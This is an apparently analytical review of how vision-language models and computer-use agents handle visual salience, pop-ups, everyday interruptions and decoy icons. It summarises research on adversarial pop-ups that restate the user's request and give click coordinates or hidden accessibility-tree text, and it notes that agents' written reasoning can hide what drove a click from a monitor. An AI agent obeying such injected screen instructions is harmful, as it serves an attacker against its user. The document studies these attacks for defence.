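A web page can easily have more than a hundred visible elements. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (*Human-Like Attention?*, 2026) used images with up to 256 items and showed the same ones to 1,250 people and three small Google models. The question was always whether the image contained a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in the three-dimensional version. The models answered without generating any reasoning first.

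When the target was the only yellow item, the models' average error rate was below 5% at every set size, and people's response times barely changed with set size. This held even when the blue distractors included both squares and circles. In conjunction searches, the models' error rate rose with set size, reaching 40 to 50% in the most varied displays.

The models sometimes missed a target even when it was a singleton. In one condition, the target was the only solid square among textured yellow squares. With 256 items, the models missed it about half the time, although they almost never reported a solid square that wasn't there. People also found this search harder than a search by colour or shape.

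One comparison suggests that people and models use colour differently when it doesn't identify the target on its own. The target was a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. When some of the distractors were blue circles, people found the target more easily, probably because they could ignore everything blue, but the models made more errors. The earlier table shows a similar pattern for GPT-4o. People did slightly better in the combined search than in the shape search, but GPT-4o did much worse, although knowing the colour should have let it skip many of the digits.

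### Counting reasoning tokens

When a model gets every answer right, its accuracy can't show a search slope. Wick therefore counted reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models generate before answering. The computation per token depends on the size of the image and the length of the text, not on the number of letters in the image. A model can therefore do more computation for a crowded display only by generating more tokens, so the token count is a rough substitute for response time.

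The study covered six model configurations from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the search for a red T among black Ts, every model answered correctly on every trial and used at most 0.5 more tokens for each additional letter.

In the conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-4o was right on 50% of trials and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 54%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right on 98%. Nearly all the errors were misses, so GPT-4o was answering "no" almost regardless of what the display contained. The newer models largely lacked this weakness, which is a reason not to assume that GPT-4o's other scores apply to them.

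GPT-5.5 achieved its accuracy by using more tokens when there were more letters. When the target was present, it used 4.98 more tokens for each added letter (95% confidence interval 3.91 to 6.06), or about 139 more for 32 letters than for 4. Across the 16 combinations of search type, set size and target presence, its token counts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's mean response times.

A model might use more tokens on a crowded display just because small letters are hard to read. To test this, Wick blurred the letters while keeping their layout and colours. GPT-5.5 used more tokens on the blurriest conjunction displays, but it used at least as many on the sharp originals as on the mildly blurred ones. So hard-to-read letters probably don't explain most of the slope.

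### When the target is absent

In a conjunction search, people's slope is about 2.8 times as steep when the target is absent as when it is present. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 instead had steeper slopes when the target was present. GPT-5.5's slope was 4.98 tokens per letter with the target present and 2.94 with it absent, while Claude Opus 4.8's slopes were 0.90 and 0.07.

Wick suggests that a model may use tokens to confirm and locate a target it has already found, and stop early when it is about to answer "no". A model that does this could still be checking items one by one, with a different rule for when to stop. Reading the reasoning text from individual trials might settle the question.

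The reversal also depends on the task. When GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls, each letter added 12.5 tokens when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, a ratio of about 3.3, in the same direction as for people. Without colour to narrow the search, GPT-5.5 apparently had no quick way to tell that the target was absent.

Small models without reasoning tokens can't take longer over a hard display, and Zhang and colleagues found that they fell back on a default answer. In the simplest conjunction search, they erred on at most 9% of trials with a target, but on more than 50% of trials without one in the largest displays. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they instead missed up to 79% of targets but were almost always right when there was none. A high score on trials with a target may therefore mean only that the model tends to answer "yes".

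### A model that barely reasons

Claude Opus 4.8 ran with adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how much reasoning it generates. It produced a median of about five tokens per trial in the first experiment. It used three or four tokens at every set size when searching for a black T among black Ls, and was always right.

Its flat line in that search shows only that the model generated almost no reasoning. A measure of reasoning can't detect differences in the processing that came before it, so the flat line doesn't mean that the T popped out. Wick points out that fixing the amount of reasoning for every model would make the comparison fairer.

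The search asymmetry experiment shows why accuracy and token use have to be considered together. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but have more trouble finding a vertical bar among tilted ones, although both displays use the same bars. Both models also had more trouble with one direction, specifically in displays containing only vertical bars, where they had to confirm that none was tilted.

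GPT-5.5 answered correctly on all 100 such displays, but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 for the opposite case. Opus 4.8 hardly reasoned and was right on 51 of 100, compared with 96 for the opposite case. On the other 49, it reported a tilted bar that wasn't there.

This case should be easy for people, because a tilted bar would pop out if it were there. The models' asymmetry therefore differs from people's. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since one asked about a "tilted" bar and the other about a "vertical" one.

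Each combination of search type, set size and target presence had only 25 trials. Even if a model gets all 25 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy extends down to about 87%. The experiment can distinguish a flat slope from a steep one, but it can't rule out a small decline in accuracy. Wick also ran many statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, which matters little for the largest effects but makes the weaker ones less certain.

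### Finding an odd item and naming what makes it odd

The SalBench benchmark seems to contradict these results. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) gave models images with one odd item and asked which features set it apart. For photographs, the seven possible answers were orientation, colour, focus, shape, size, location and pattern. The synthetic images were 7-by-7 grids of items, with three possible answers. GPT-4o scored 47.6 on the photographs and 89.2 on the grids.

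These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For colour, precision is the share of the model's "colour" answers that are right, and recall is the share of images with an odd colour for which the model answers "colour". The score for each feature is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and the overall score is the average over the features. A rare feature therefore counts as much as a common one.

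GPT-4o's low score on photographs probably reflects trouble describing the difference more than trouble finding the odd item. Showing the model where to look didn't help. It scored 42.6 when the researchers drew a red box around the odd item and 47.3 when they gave its coordinates.

People can also spot an odd item without being sure how it differs. Someone may immediately see the one broken biscuit on a plate but hesitate over whether it differs in shape, size or pattern. In a photograph, the odd item often differs in several ways, and a model that names only the most obvious one loses points for missing the rest. Burden and colleagues asked where the target was, so models didn't have to describe how it differed.

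It is also possible to name the feature without finding the item. GPT-4o's colour score stayed high in photographs with many distractors, while some other scores fell:

| Distractors | Colour | Pattern | Location | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 | 88.2 | 57.0 | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| 7 to 15 | 90.1 | 53.3 | 27.5 | 48.2 |
| 15 to 25 | 91.5 | 45.1 | 12.5 | 45.2 |
| More than 25 | 89.8 | 29.4 | 4.8 | 41.6 |

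The results in the colour column for real photographs may not reflect pop-out, because the odd item differs in colour in about 84% of the photographs in the underlying collection. If the proportion is similar in the benchmark, a model that always answered "colour" would have a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 1, for a score of about 91, which is roughly what GPT-4o achieved. The synthetic grids avoid this problem because the three features are about equally common. However, they always contain 49 items, so they can't be used to test the effect of set size.

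A similar calculation casts doubt on the benchmark's training result. Dahou and colleagues trained four small models on a million generated images of odd items, and the models still scored only 16 to 19 on the grids. A model that always answered "orientation" would score about 17. The trained models may have been repeating one answer, and if so, we can infer little from their scores about what they could see.

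### Predicting where people look

In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models See Like Humans?*, Lin, Ye and Lau (2024) asked models what attracts human attention. Their benchmark, HVSBench, has about 85,000 questions based on records of where people looked and what they found prominent. Some questions ask which of several objects stands out most, and others ask for the path a person's eyes would take. Overall, people answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 28% for random guessing.

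Newer models have narrowed the gap. Lin, Ye and colleagues' *Do MLLMs Exhibit Human-like Perceptual Behaviors?* uses a later version of the benchmark, on which the best model overall, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 48.5%. The best score for picking the most prominent object was 51.9%, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 77% for people in the earlier version. Asked which of two eye paths came from a person searching the image, Qwen3-VL was right 87% of the time. But no model ranked a set of objects correctly by prominence more than 15% of the time.

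Screenshots are closer to what a computer-use agent sees. *UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) used 1,980 images of web pages, desktop and mobile interfaces and posters, and eye-tracking data from 62 people. Nine models predicted 30 to 50 points where people would look, and the researchers blurred these points into a map and compared it with the human one. A correlation of 1 would mean the two maps had the same pattern.

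The models were better at predicting where people looked over the full seven seconds of viewing than in the first second, when a salient item should have its strongest effect. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation for the full seven seconds, 0.408, but only 0.217 for the first second. The highest correlation for the first second was 0.227, from Claude Opus 4.6.

UI-TARS 1.5, a model built to operate interfaces, came last with a score of 0.086. Song and colleagues conclude that operating an interface and predicting human gaze are different abilities. The model may attend to the button it needs to click and still be bad at an unfamiliar task such as listing where people's eyes would go, so its low score doesn't show that it attends to the wrong parts of a screen when operating an interface.

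The same objection applies to high scores. An experienced web designer can predict that visitors will look first at a large photograph, even if the designer looks first at a misaligned menu. A model can likewise predict where people will look from what it has learned about people and design. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short explanation of what tends to attract human attention, including that salient objects are often near the centre. Its score for picking the most prominent object rose from 31% to 42%. The images were the same, so the improvement came from the information about people.

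A model's gaze predictions therefore describe where people would look. To learn what draws the model's own attention, researchers have to measure its attention scores or change an item on the screen and see whether its actions change.

### How far claim 1 holds

The evidence for claim 1 is fairly strong for an item of a unique colour. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed flat with up to 99 distractors, the Google models made few errors with up to 256 items, and the reasoning models in Wick's study needed almost no extra tokens with up to 32. A crowded page is therefore unlikely to hide a brightly coloured item from a capable model. The claim doesn't apply to every singleton, because models had trouble with small differences in size and with an unusual texture.

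These results only partly answer the doubt raised by the softmax formula, in which every added token takes a share of the attention weight. Burden and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept their images the same size, so adding distractors replaced patches of empty background with patches containing possible competitors, without adding vision tokens. A flat line shows that these competitors did little harm, but the experiments did not test the effect of the extra tokens that a larger screenshot would add.

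These studies also don't show that an unusual item would draw a model away from another task. Wick's question named the red T, Zhang and colleagues' question named the yellow square, and SalBench asked about the odd item directly. Even when GPT-4o was looking for a 2 and the prompt left out its colour, the only red digit was always the right answer. Testing for capture would require an additional-singleton experiment, in which the odd item is never the answer.

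## Do conspicuous pop-ups capture computer-use agents?

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) ran something close to an additional-singleton experiment by adding pop-ups to the screens agents were working on. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up on 86% of the steps at which it appeared. When the researchers removed the pop-up's text but kept the box, the agents they retested clicked it on fewer than 4% of steps.

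### The pop-up attack

Fifty of the tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a real desktop system, and 72 came from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The researchers used easy tasks from both so that the agents would have a fair chance of succeeding without the attack. An agent could take up to 15 steps on an OSWorld task and 30 on a web task.

Some of the agents received only a screenshot. Others, which I will call tagged agents, received a screenshot with a numbered tag on each element and the accessibility tree, which lists in text what is on the screen.

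The pop-up had up to four parts. A headline summed up the user's request in a few words, an instruction gave the exact position or tag number to click, and a label at the bottom made the box look like a button. For tagged agents, the pop-up also had a description in the accessibility tree, which isn't visible on screen. Real attackers usually couldn't write such a headline because they don't know what the user asked for.

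A program put the box in an empty part of the screen at every step where there was room. The box covered none of the elements the program had detected, so the agent could continue its task without clicking it. Clicking the box did nothing, and it could appear again at the next step.

The five models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. Their averages were:

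| | Steps with a click on the pop-up | Task success without pop-ups | Task success with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot agents, OSWorld | 93% | 15% | 3% |
| Tagged agents, OSWorld | 92% | 36% | 6% |
| Tagged agents, VisualWebArena | 73% | 53% | 46% |
| Average | 86% | 35% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 47% relative reduction in task success, from 35% to 18%, and nearly all of it comes from the desktop tasks. On the web tasks, agents clicked the pop-up at most steps and still succeeded almost as often as before. More than half of those tasks take five steps or fewer, so an agent with 30 steps could waste many of them and still finish. In a real attack, the first click might install malware or open a fraudulent site, so the attack could do harm even if the agent went on to finish the task.

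The click rate counts steps, which can make a weak attack look safer than it is. If an agent clicks with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one click in k steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If steps were independent, an agent with a 10% chance of clicking a pop-up at each step would have a 65% chance of clicking at least once in ten steps. Real clicks are not independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Even so, when the per-step click rate was below 20%, the share of tasks with at least one click was usually several times higher than that rate.

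These agents were not very capable. Without any attack, the screenshot agents completed only 15% of the tasks, even though the researchers had picked easy ones. An agent that doesn't know what to do next may be more willing to follow a suggestion on the screen. The failed attacks fit this idea. For example, when the task called for a terminal and one was already open, agents tended to type the command instead of clicking the pop-up.

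### Which parts of the pop-up matter

To find out why the attack worked, Zhang and colleagues changed the pop-up and measured the click rate again. They used GPT-4 Turbo for the desktop tasks and GPT-4o for the web tasks. The figures are percentages of steps with a click on the pop-up:

| Version of the pop-up | Screenshot agent, OSWorld | Tagged agent, OSWorld | Tagged agent, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
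| Full version | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| No text | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Headline guesses the user's request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Headline is a false virus warning | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Instruction says to click "here" | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Instruction gives a random place to click | 11.8 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| No description in the accessibility tree | – | 68.1 | 42.9 |

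Halving the pop-up's size reduced the attack's success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, while removing the text reduced it by 62 to 91. A box without text is therefore not enough to make these agents click.

This is only half of the test of claim 3 (physical distinctness as the cause), because no version kept the words but made the pop-up inconspicuous. The half-size version came nearest, but its text was probably still easy to read. The full version also drew clicks on over 90% of desktop steps, so any added effect of a more striking look would be hard to detect. Appearance may still help an agent notice the text.

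The blank box may have lowered the tagged agent's success without drawing clicks. With the box on the screen, success fell from 52% to 38% on OSWorld and from 64% to 53% on VisualWebArena. The drops amount to seven and eight tasks, so chance could account for part of them. If the effect is real, it resembles laboratory findings in people, where an irrelevant singleton slows the search but rarely changes the answer.

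The program placed pop-ups at random within the free space, and the researchers did not compare positions. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a pop-up in the centre would draw more clicks than one in a corner.

When Zhang and colleagues delayed the pop-ups until after the seventh step, the click rate fell from 93% to 80% for the screenshot agent and from 92% to 88% for the tagged agent. They suggest that a record of normal work in the agent's memory gave it some protection.

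#### The headline

In the full version, the headline repeats what the user wants. When a language model instead guessed the request from the contents of the screen, the average click rate fell from 82% to 32%. An attacker who knows nothing about the user can therefore still get a click in about one of every three steps.

The false virus warning was unrelated to the task, yet the screenshot agent clicked it about as often as it clicked the full version. The agent tended to deal with the supposed virus before continuing the task. The tagged agents were more cautious, perhaps because they also read the warning in the accessibility tree and their safety training was mostly about text. A pop-up therefore doesn't have to match the task to capture an agent, but one that doesn't match may need to give the agent another reason to click, such as urgency.

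This looks more like contingent capture, which depends on the searcher's goal, than capture by salience. A headline about changing a username draws clicks from an agent that has to change a username. The blank box, which has salience but no match with the task in the priority formula, gets almost no clicks.

#### The instruction

The formula has no term for instructions, because a red diamond in a laboratory display doesn't contain any. If a pop-up contains instructions, the agent reads them along with the user's request and may try to follow both.

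In the version with a random place to click, the instructions in the box directed agents to that place instead of to the box itself. If agents were going for the conspicuous object, they should have kept clicking the box, but the click rate dropped below 14% everywhere. On the web tasks, where the random place was always some other clickable element, task success fell to 35%, lower than with the full attack. The agents seem to have followed the written instructions.

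More oddly, the screenshot agent clicked the pop-up on 93% of steps when the pop-up gave its own coordinates, but on 11% when it said "here" instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's difficulty locating things on the screen. If so, the agent might have tried to click the pop-up and missed, which would count as a failed attack.

The task results give some reason to doubt that the agent often aimed at the pop-up and missed. It completed 9 of the 50 tasks without pop-ups, 7 with the "here" version, and only 1 each with the full and random versions. If it had wasted its steps on missed clicks, it should have failed more tasks with the "here" version. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks, but it suggests that the agent mostly ignored an instruction it couldn't follow by copying two numbers. Models that locate buttons reliably don't need the numbers, so the result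 may not hold for newer agents.

#### What the agents wrote

The agents wrote down their reasoning before each action. The researchers read 50 of these passages from successful attacks on each kind of desktop agent. About nine in ten passages mentioned the position or tag number from the instruction. Tagged agents mentioned the headline in 62% of passages, and screenshot agents in 2%.

Those written reasons do not reliably show what caused the clicks. The screenshot agent almost never mentioned the headline, but replacing the headline with a guess cut the click rate by nearly 40 percentage points. In one case, the agent had to look up flights from New York to Columbus. It correctly wrote that the next step was to click the "From" field but then gave coordinates that followed the pop-up's instruction, so someone monitoring only the written reasoning would not have noticed the error.

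### Capture, recovery and obstruction

The pop-ups in this attack never blocked the agent's task, but many real ones do. A modal dialog, for example, is a box that disables everything behind it until someone closes it. An agent that clicks the offer in the box has been captured, while one that closes the box and returns to its task has recovered. An agent may also fail without being captured, because it keeps trying to use a button that the box covers.

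An agent has to notice a modal dialog to close it. The dialog is irrelevant to the user's goal but highly relevant to the next action, so an agent that attends to it immediately may be working well. This is another reason to distinguish capture of attention from capture of action. None of the studies in this section measured attention.

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scored these outcomes largely separately, in a setting with no attacker. Each of its 1,198 screenshots came with a goal, and the model had to choose a single next action. In 662 of them, a box with an advertisement, notification or alert covered part of an online shop's home page. The correct response was to reject the offer or click the cross. Following the box counted as distraction, and choosing an action that wasn't available on the screen counted as invalid.

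The researchers tested ten models under different working methods. In the simplest, the model saw the screenshot and answered. In another, it first listed everything on the screen that it could click. In a third, the researchers gave it a correct list of the available actions.

| Model and method | Rejected or closed the box | Followed the box | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, screenshot only | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
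| GPT-4o, own list first | 38.3% | 16.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o, correct list supplied | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshot only | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own list first | 42.6% | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct list supplied | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |

When GPT-4o made its own list, its failure rate rose from 13% to 62%, with most of the increase coming from invalid actions. Ma and colleagues found that the models often skipped the pop-up and tried to use an element behind it that was visible but couldn't be clicked. In these cases the pop-up had, if anything, too little influence on the model, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the pop-ups had become far more distracting.

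With the correct list, invalid actions nearly disappeared, but GPT-4o followed the box four times as often as with the screenshot alone. This may be partly because some boxes contained several fields and options. Distracting actions therefore made up a large share of the list, and a model that chose carelessly would often pick one.

Some invalid actions seem to have been failed attempts to close the box rather than obstructions. SeeClick, a small model trained to operate interfaces, gave invalid answers 91% of the time and followed the box only 2% of the time. It often clicked the extreme top right corner of the screen, apparently trying to close the box but missing the cross. The weaker general models were easier to capture. GLM-4V followed the box in 59% of cases and closed it in under 5%.

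GPT-4o appears in both studies. As a screenshot agent, it clicked the attack pop-ups on 96% of steps, but it followed only 6.5% of these ordinary boxes. The ordinary boxes were probably no less conspicuous, since they covered part of the page. But they advertised something other than what the user wanted, and they could be dismissed. The set-ups also differed in other ways; for example, one had many steps and the other had only one.

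A follow-up by Ma and colleagues suggests that a pop-up's wording affects whether agents follow it. They kept a simple box with an accept button and a reject button, but reworded the accept button so that it could also seem to serve the user's goal. GPT-4o's rate of following the box rose from 5% to 39%. Making the reject button sound emotional, as some apps do when a user tries to leave, also raised the rate, to 33%. The test used only eight goals, but the increases are large.

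### Newer agents and everyday interruptions

Results from 2024 models are weak evidence of how often current agents click. *RiOSWorld*, a benchmark by Yang, Shao and colleagues, adds results for models up to about a year newer. It includes 50 tasks with pop-ups or advertisements on a live virtual machine, and it tests ten models, some as recent as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A language model judged from each agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent intended to take the risky action, and a fixed rule checked whether the agent had taken it.

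On average, the agents showed the intention in 90% of tasks and completed the action in 57%. The figures were 96% and 14% for GPT-4.1, and 92% and 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1's low completion rate is not reassuring, because the judge's verdict suggests that the model often intended to click but failed. The rates are also high by design, because Yang and colleagues favoured tasks in which agents often fell for the risk and made some of the risks easier to trigger.

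Two benchmarks from 2026 test more recent models with interruptions that aren't designed to deceive them. They mainly measure whether the agent completes the task, so they show how much an interruption harms performance but little about how it does so.

#### Interruptions on Android

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AnTrap, a set of 236 tasks on an Android emulator. While an agent works, the software triggers one of ten kinds of anomaly. The kind closest to a pop-up is the external interruption, which covers unexpected windows, system alerts and sudden jumps to another app. The researchers checked that every task could still be completed. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

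| | No trouble | External interruption | Part of the screen obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 57.6% |

Across all 16 models, interruptions lowered success by about 11 points on average, while rendering errors and missing images that hid part of the interface lowered it by about 4. Hidden content therefore probably doesn't explain all of the harm from interruptions. Capture may explain some of the rest, but an agent can also lose its place when another app opens, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

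A drop of 10 points is much smaller than the near-total collapse that the attack caused on OSWorld. The difference isn't evidence of progress between 2024 and 2026, because an ordinary alert doesn't name the user's task or give coordinates to click, and GPT-4o already handled most ordinary boxes in 2024. The Android results show that recent models still have trouble with interruptions, but not how those models would respond to a pop-up written for them.

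Reasoning before acting did not consistently help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3 points to interruptions, compared with 14 for the standard version, but the reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 lost more than the standard one, 13 points against 10. Training a model on interrupted tasks recovered part of the loss.

#### Promotions, calls and tiny close buttons

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of interface noise to 172 web tasks and 35 Android tasks. The noise included cookie banners, full-screen promotions, incoming calls, slow pages, blurred text, and pop-ups with a close button that is hard to hit. The study compared seven agent frameworks, the programs that pass screens to a model and carry out its actions. Six ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, with at most ten steps per attempt and three attempts per task.

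Every framework did worse with noise, with relative drops of 14% to 79%. The best one fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The two Android frameworks used the same model and both completed 40% of the clean tasks, but with noise one fell to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%. How much noise disrupts an agent therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself.

The researchers grouped the noise by what it mainly affects. Visual noise reduced success by 16%, less than misleading content (27%) or timing problems (35%). The visual group includes banners and promotions, which stand out, but also blurred pages and small fonts, which make nothing stand out, so the 16% figure doesn't show that appearance matters little. Effects also varied widely between individual types of noise. No attempt succeeded when one web page was put in a window inside another, which counts as visual noise,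 or when a full-screen incoming call appeared.

Two other measures reflect the agents' behavior more directly. The first is the share of runs without an unsafe action, such as ending up on a page that announces a hijacking. For the Claude framework, this share fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, so about one noisy run in five included an unsafe action, which might matter to the user even if the agent completed the task.

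The other measure counts the replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn the list of steps in a noisy run into the list from a clean run, then divides by the length of the clean run. For tasks that the agent completed both times, pop-ups with tiny close buttons had the highest score, 1.6, which is about eight changes for a clean run of five steps. Task success alone would record no harm here because the agents reached the goal, but they took a very different route, as one would expect if they had to struggle with the pop-up first.

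Wu and colleagues also trace two failures. In one, the agent had to look up how many calories a food contains. In the clean run, it read the answer from the search results. In the noisy run, it typed its query into an injected search box, clicked the box's icon when nothing happened, and landed on the hijacking page. It used the browser's back button but finished without an answer. In the other failure, an agent looking for a white dress clicked a deceptive banner and searched the source code of the page it opened. It then gave up, returned to the shop and typed the right query, but ran out of steps.

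Both agents were captured, but both noticed that something had gone wrong and tried to fix it. The second might have recovered with a larger step limit, and its task would then have counted as a success. Unlike the banner, the search box needed no instruction to click, because an agent that has to search for something already has good reason to use one.

### Would people click?

Zhang and colleagues write that people would typically recognise and ignore the study's pop-ups. That is plausible, but they did not test it on people. Their argument concerns experienced users, and they themselves compare agents with people who need training to recognise fraudulent emails.

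In the Android study, trained people completed 94.1% of tasks both with and without everyday interruptions, while the best model's completion rate fell by 9 points. The people worked from the screen alone and were not warned of what would happen. In a pilot for *RealGUINoise*, people completed a sample of the noisy tasks within the agents' ten-step limit.

These people clearly recovered from interruptions better than the agents did. Their success doesn't show whether they were also captured less often, because someone who opens an advertisement by mistake, closes it and finishes the task still counts as successful. The laboratory evidence suggests that the unexpected window did draw their attention, since sudden onsets are among the hardest things for people to ignore. A fair comparison would show people and agents the same pop-ups, including the version that repeats the user's request, and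 record where each looked and clicked. A person might find that version suspicious or mistake it for the button they were looking for.

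## Do decoys work because they stand out or because they look relevant?

Ordinary icons without instructions are a better test of pop-out than pop-ups with instructions on where to click, because much of the effect of those pop-ups comes from their words. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pasted harmless icons onto screenshots and counted how often models clicked in the wrong place. Icons chosen to suit the target drew many clicks, while randomly chosen icons drew almost none.

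### Chosen icons and random icons

Each of the 885 cases was a screenshot from a phone, desktop or website with an instruction that called for one click on one element. The researchers kept only cases that two specialist models got right without added icons. For every other model, they also left out the cases that model got wrong without added icons.

A vision-language model received the screen, the instruction and the correct element, and described an icon to add and where to put it. A program then pasted in the closest match from a large collection of real interface elements. The icon could not cover the correct element or be a near-copy of it. If the click was still correct, the process continued for up to five rounds of three attempts each, and the icons from the best attempt in each round stayed on the screen.

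The study used one success measure for missing the target and a stricter one for clicking an added icon. Only the second shows that the decoy captured the action. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each outcome occurred at least once:

| Model | Missed target, random icons | Missed target, chosen icons | Clicked a chosen icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 23.3% |
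| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 15.3% |

All 19 models, from 8 families, missed more often with chosen icons than with random ones, and the most robust models missed 3.5 to 6.9 times as often. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because a case with chosen icons was counted if any of up to 15 attempts succeeded, while testing with random icons ended after 15 icons, which could take as few as five attempts. A fairer comparison is a single attempt with up to three chosen icons against the first three random ones. On that comparison, UI-TARS missed 6.2% of the time with chosen icons and 2.4% with random ones, and GUI-Owl-7B missed 10.9% with chosen icons and 8.5% with random ones.

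The stricter measure gives clearer evidence. After a model's first miss in a case, the researchers let the attack continue and recorded all the remaining attempts:

| Later attempts | Missed target | Clicked an added icon |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, chosen icons | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| UI-TARS, random icons | 57.9% | 0.75% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, chosen icons | 52.1% | 16.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, random icons | 35.4% | 0.45% |

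UI-TARS missed about equally often with both kinds of icon, probably because these were cases it had already found difficult. But with chosen icons, 39% of its misses landed on the icon, compared with 1.3% with random icons. The average random icon covered a little over 1% of the screen, so clicks at random points would have hit it about as often. The random icons therefore don't seem to have attracted the model's clicks, though they may have disrupted it.

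Yang and colleagues call the chosen icons persistent attractors. This slightly overstates the result, because the attack kept changing the screen between attempts. The result shows that icons chosen this way keep drawing clicks, but not that any single icon does.

The effect also carried over between models, so it isn't a quirk of one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed in 22.2% of cases with icons selected against UI-TARS and in 21.9% with icons selected against GUI-Owl-7B. Being good at computer tasks doesn't guarantee protection. EvoCUA-32B, the best open model on OSWorld at the time of the study, missed in about 38% of cases, compared with about 25% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-32B.

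### Why this resembles contingent capture

In a pilot of about 20 cases, the program mostly retrieved icons that had little to do with the target. In more than 95% of attempts, the click still landed within 1% of the screen's diagonal from the target's centre. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for the model that chose the icons so that it would describe more relevant ones.

An icon's position contributed to the attack's success, but what the icon showed mattered more. In a test that kept the chosen descriptions but placed the icons at random, UI-TARS missed in 27.4% of cases and clicked an added icon in 16.3%, compared with 33.0% and 23.7% for the full method.

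The random icons drew no clicks, which suggests that an icon had to resemble the target of the model's task to capture the model, as in contingent capture. In the priority formula, the match with the task seems to count for much more than salience.

The experiment doesn't rule out a role for salience, because nobody designed the random icons to stand out. They came from ordinary interfaces, and the program pasted them onto screens already full of similar items. A grey settings icon among twenty other grey icons doesn't pop out. The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant item usually has no effect, but a very conspicuous one still might.

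The chosen icons have the opposite problem. The search kept the icons that moved the click furthest, so if bright colours help, it would have favoured bright icons even though brightness wasn't a criterion. The study didn't measure how salient the icons were. It also didn't test separately whether a decoy seems relevant because it shares the target's shape and colour or because it suggests the same function, even if it looks quite different.

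Relevance can have a strong effect even when appearance plays no part. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work in a text terminal, where no item can stand out by its colour or size. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to its task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding workspace, and 50% of those closely related to the task.

### Changing only an item's appearance

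In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested claim 3 directly with saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. They picked the first item on each page, such as a laptop or a hotel, and made 48 versions that differed only in that item's appearance or position. Four agents scrolled through the pages and clicked whichever item they preferred, with 50 trials for each version.

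A coloured background raised the share of trials in which the agent clicked the item by 11.7 percentage points on average. Larger cards also drew more clicks. Qwen3-VL-8B clicked the card in 32% of trials at its normal size and in 68% when it was 1.5 times as large. Fonts and text colours had little consistent effect.

GLM-4.1V clicked the original item in 28% of trials, a version with a green background in 77%, and one with a purple background in 6%. These results are good evidence that appearance alone can change what an agent clicks. They are weaker evidence that distinctness is the reason, because both colours set the item apart from its neighbours and only green raised its click rate. The purple may have made the text harder to read, or the model may favour some colours. Giving every item on the page the same green background would help to settle this. If the item then lost its advantage,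 distinctness would be the likely cause.

Legible text seems to matter too. Blurring an item's picture rarely reduced clicks, but blurring the whole card, including its text, usually did.

The agents' written reasoning didn't always reflect the effect. GLM-4.1V mentioned the item in 41% of trials with the original background and 40% with the green one, although it clicked the item almost three times as often when the background was green.

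#### Position and badges

In the same study, OpenAI's agent clicked the item in 36% of trials when it was at the top of the list and in under 6% when it was in a sidebar. An experiment with an online shop suggests that salience doesn't explain this difference.

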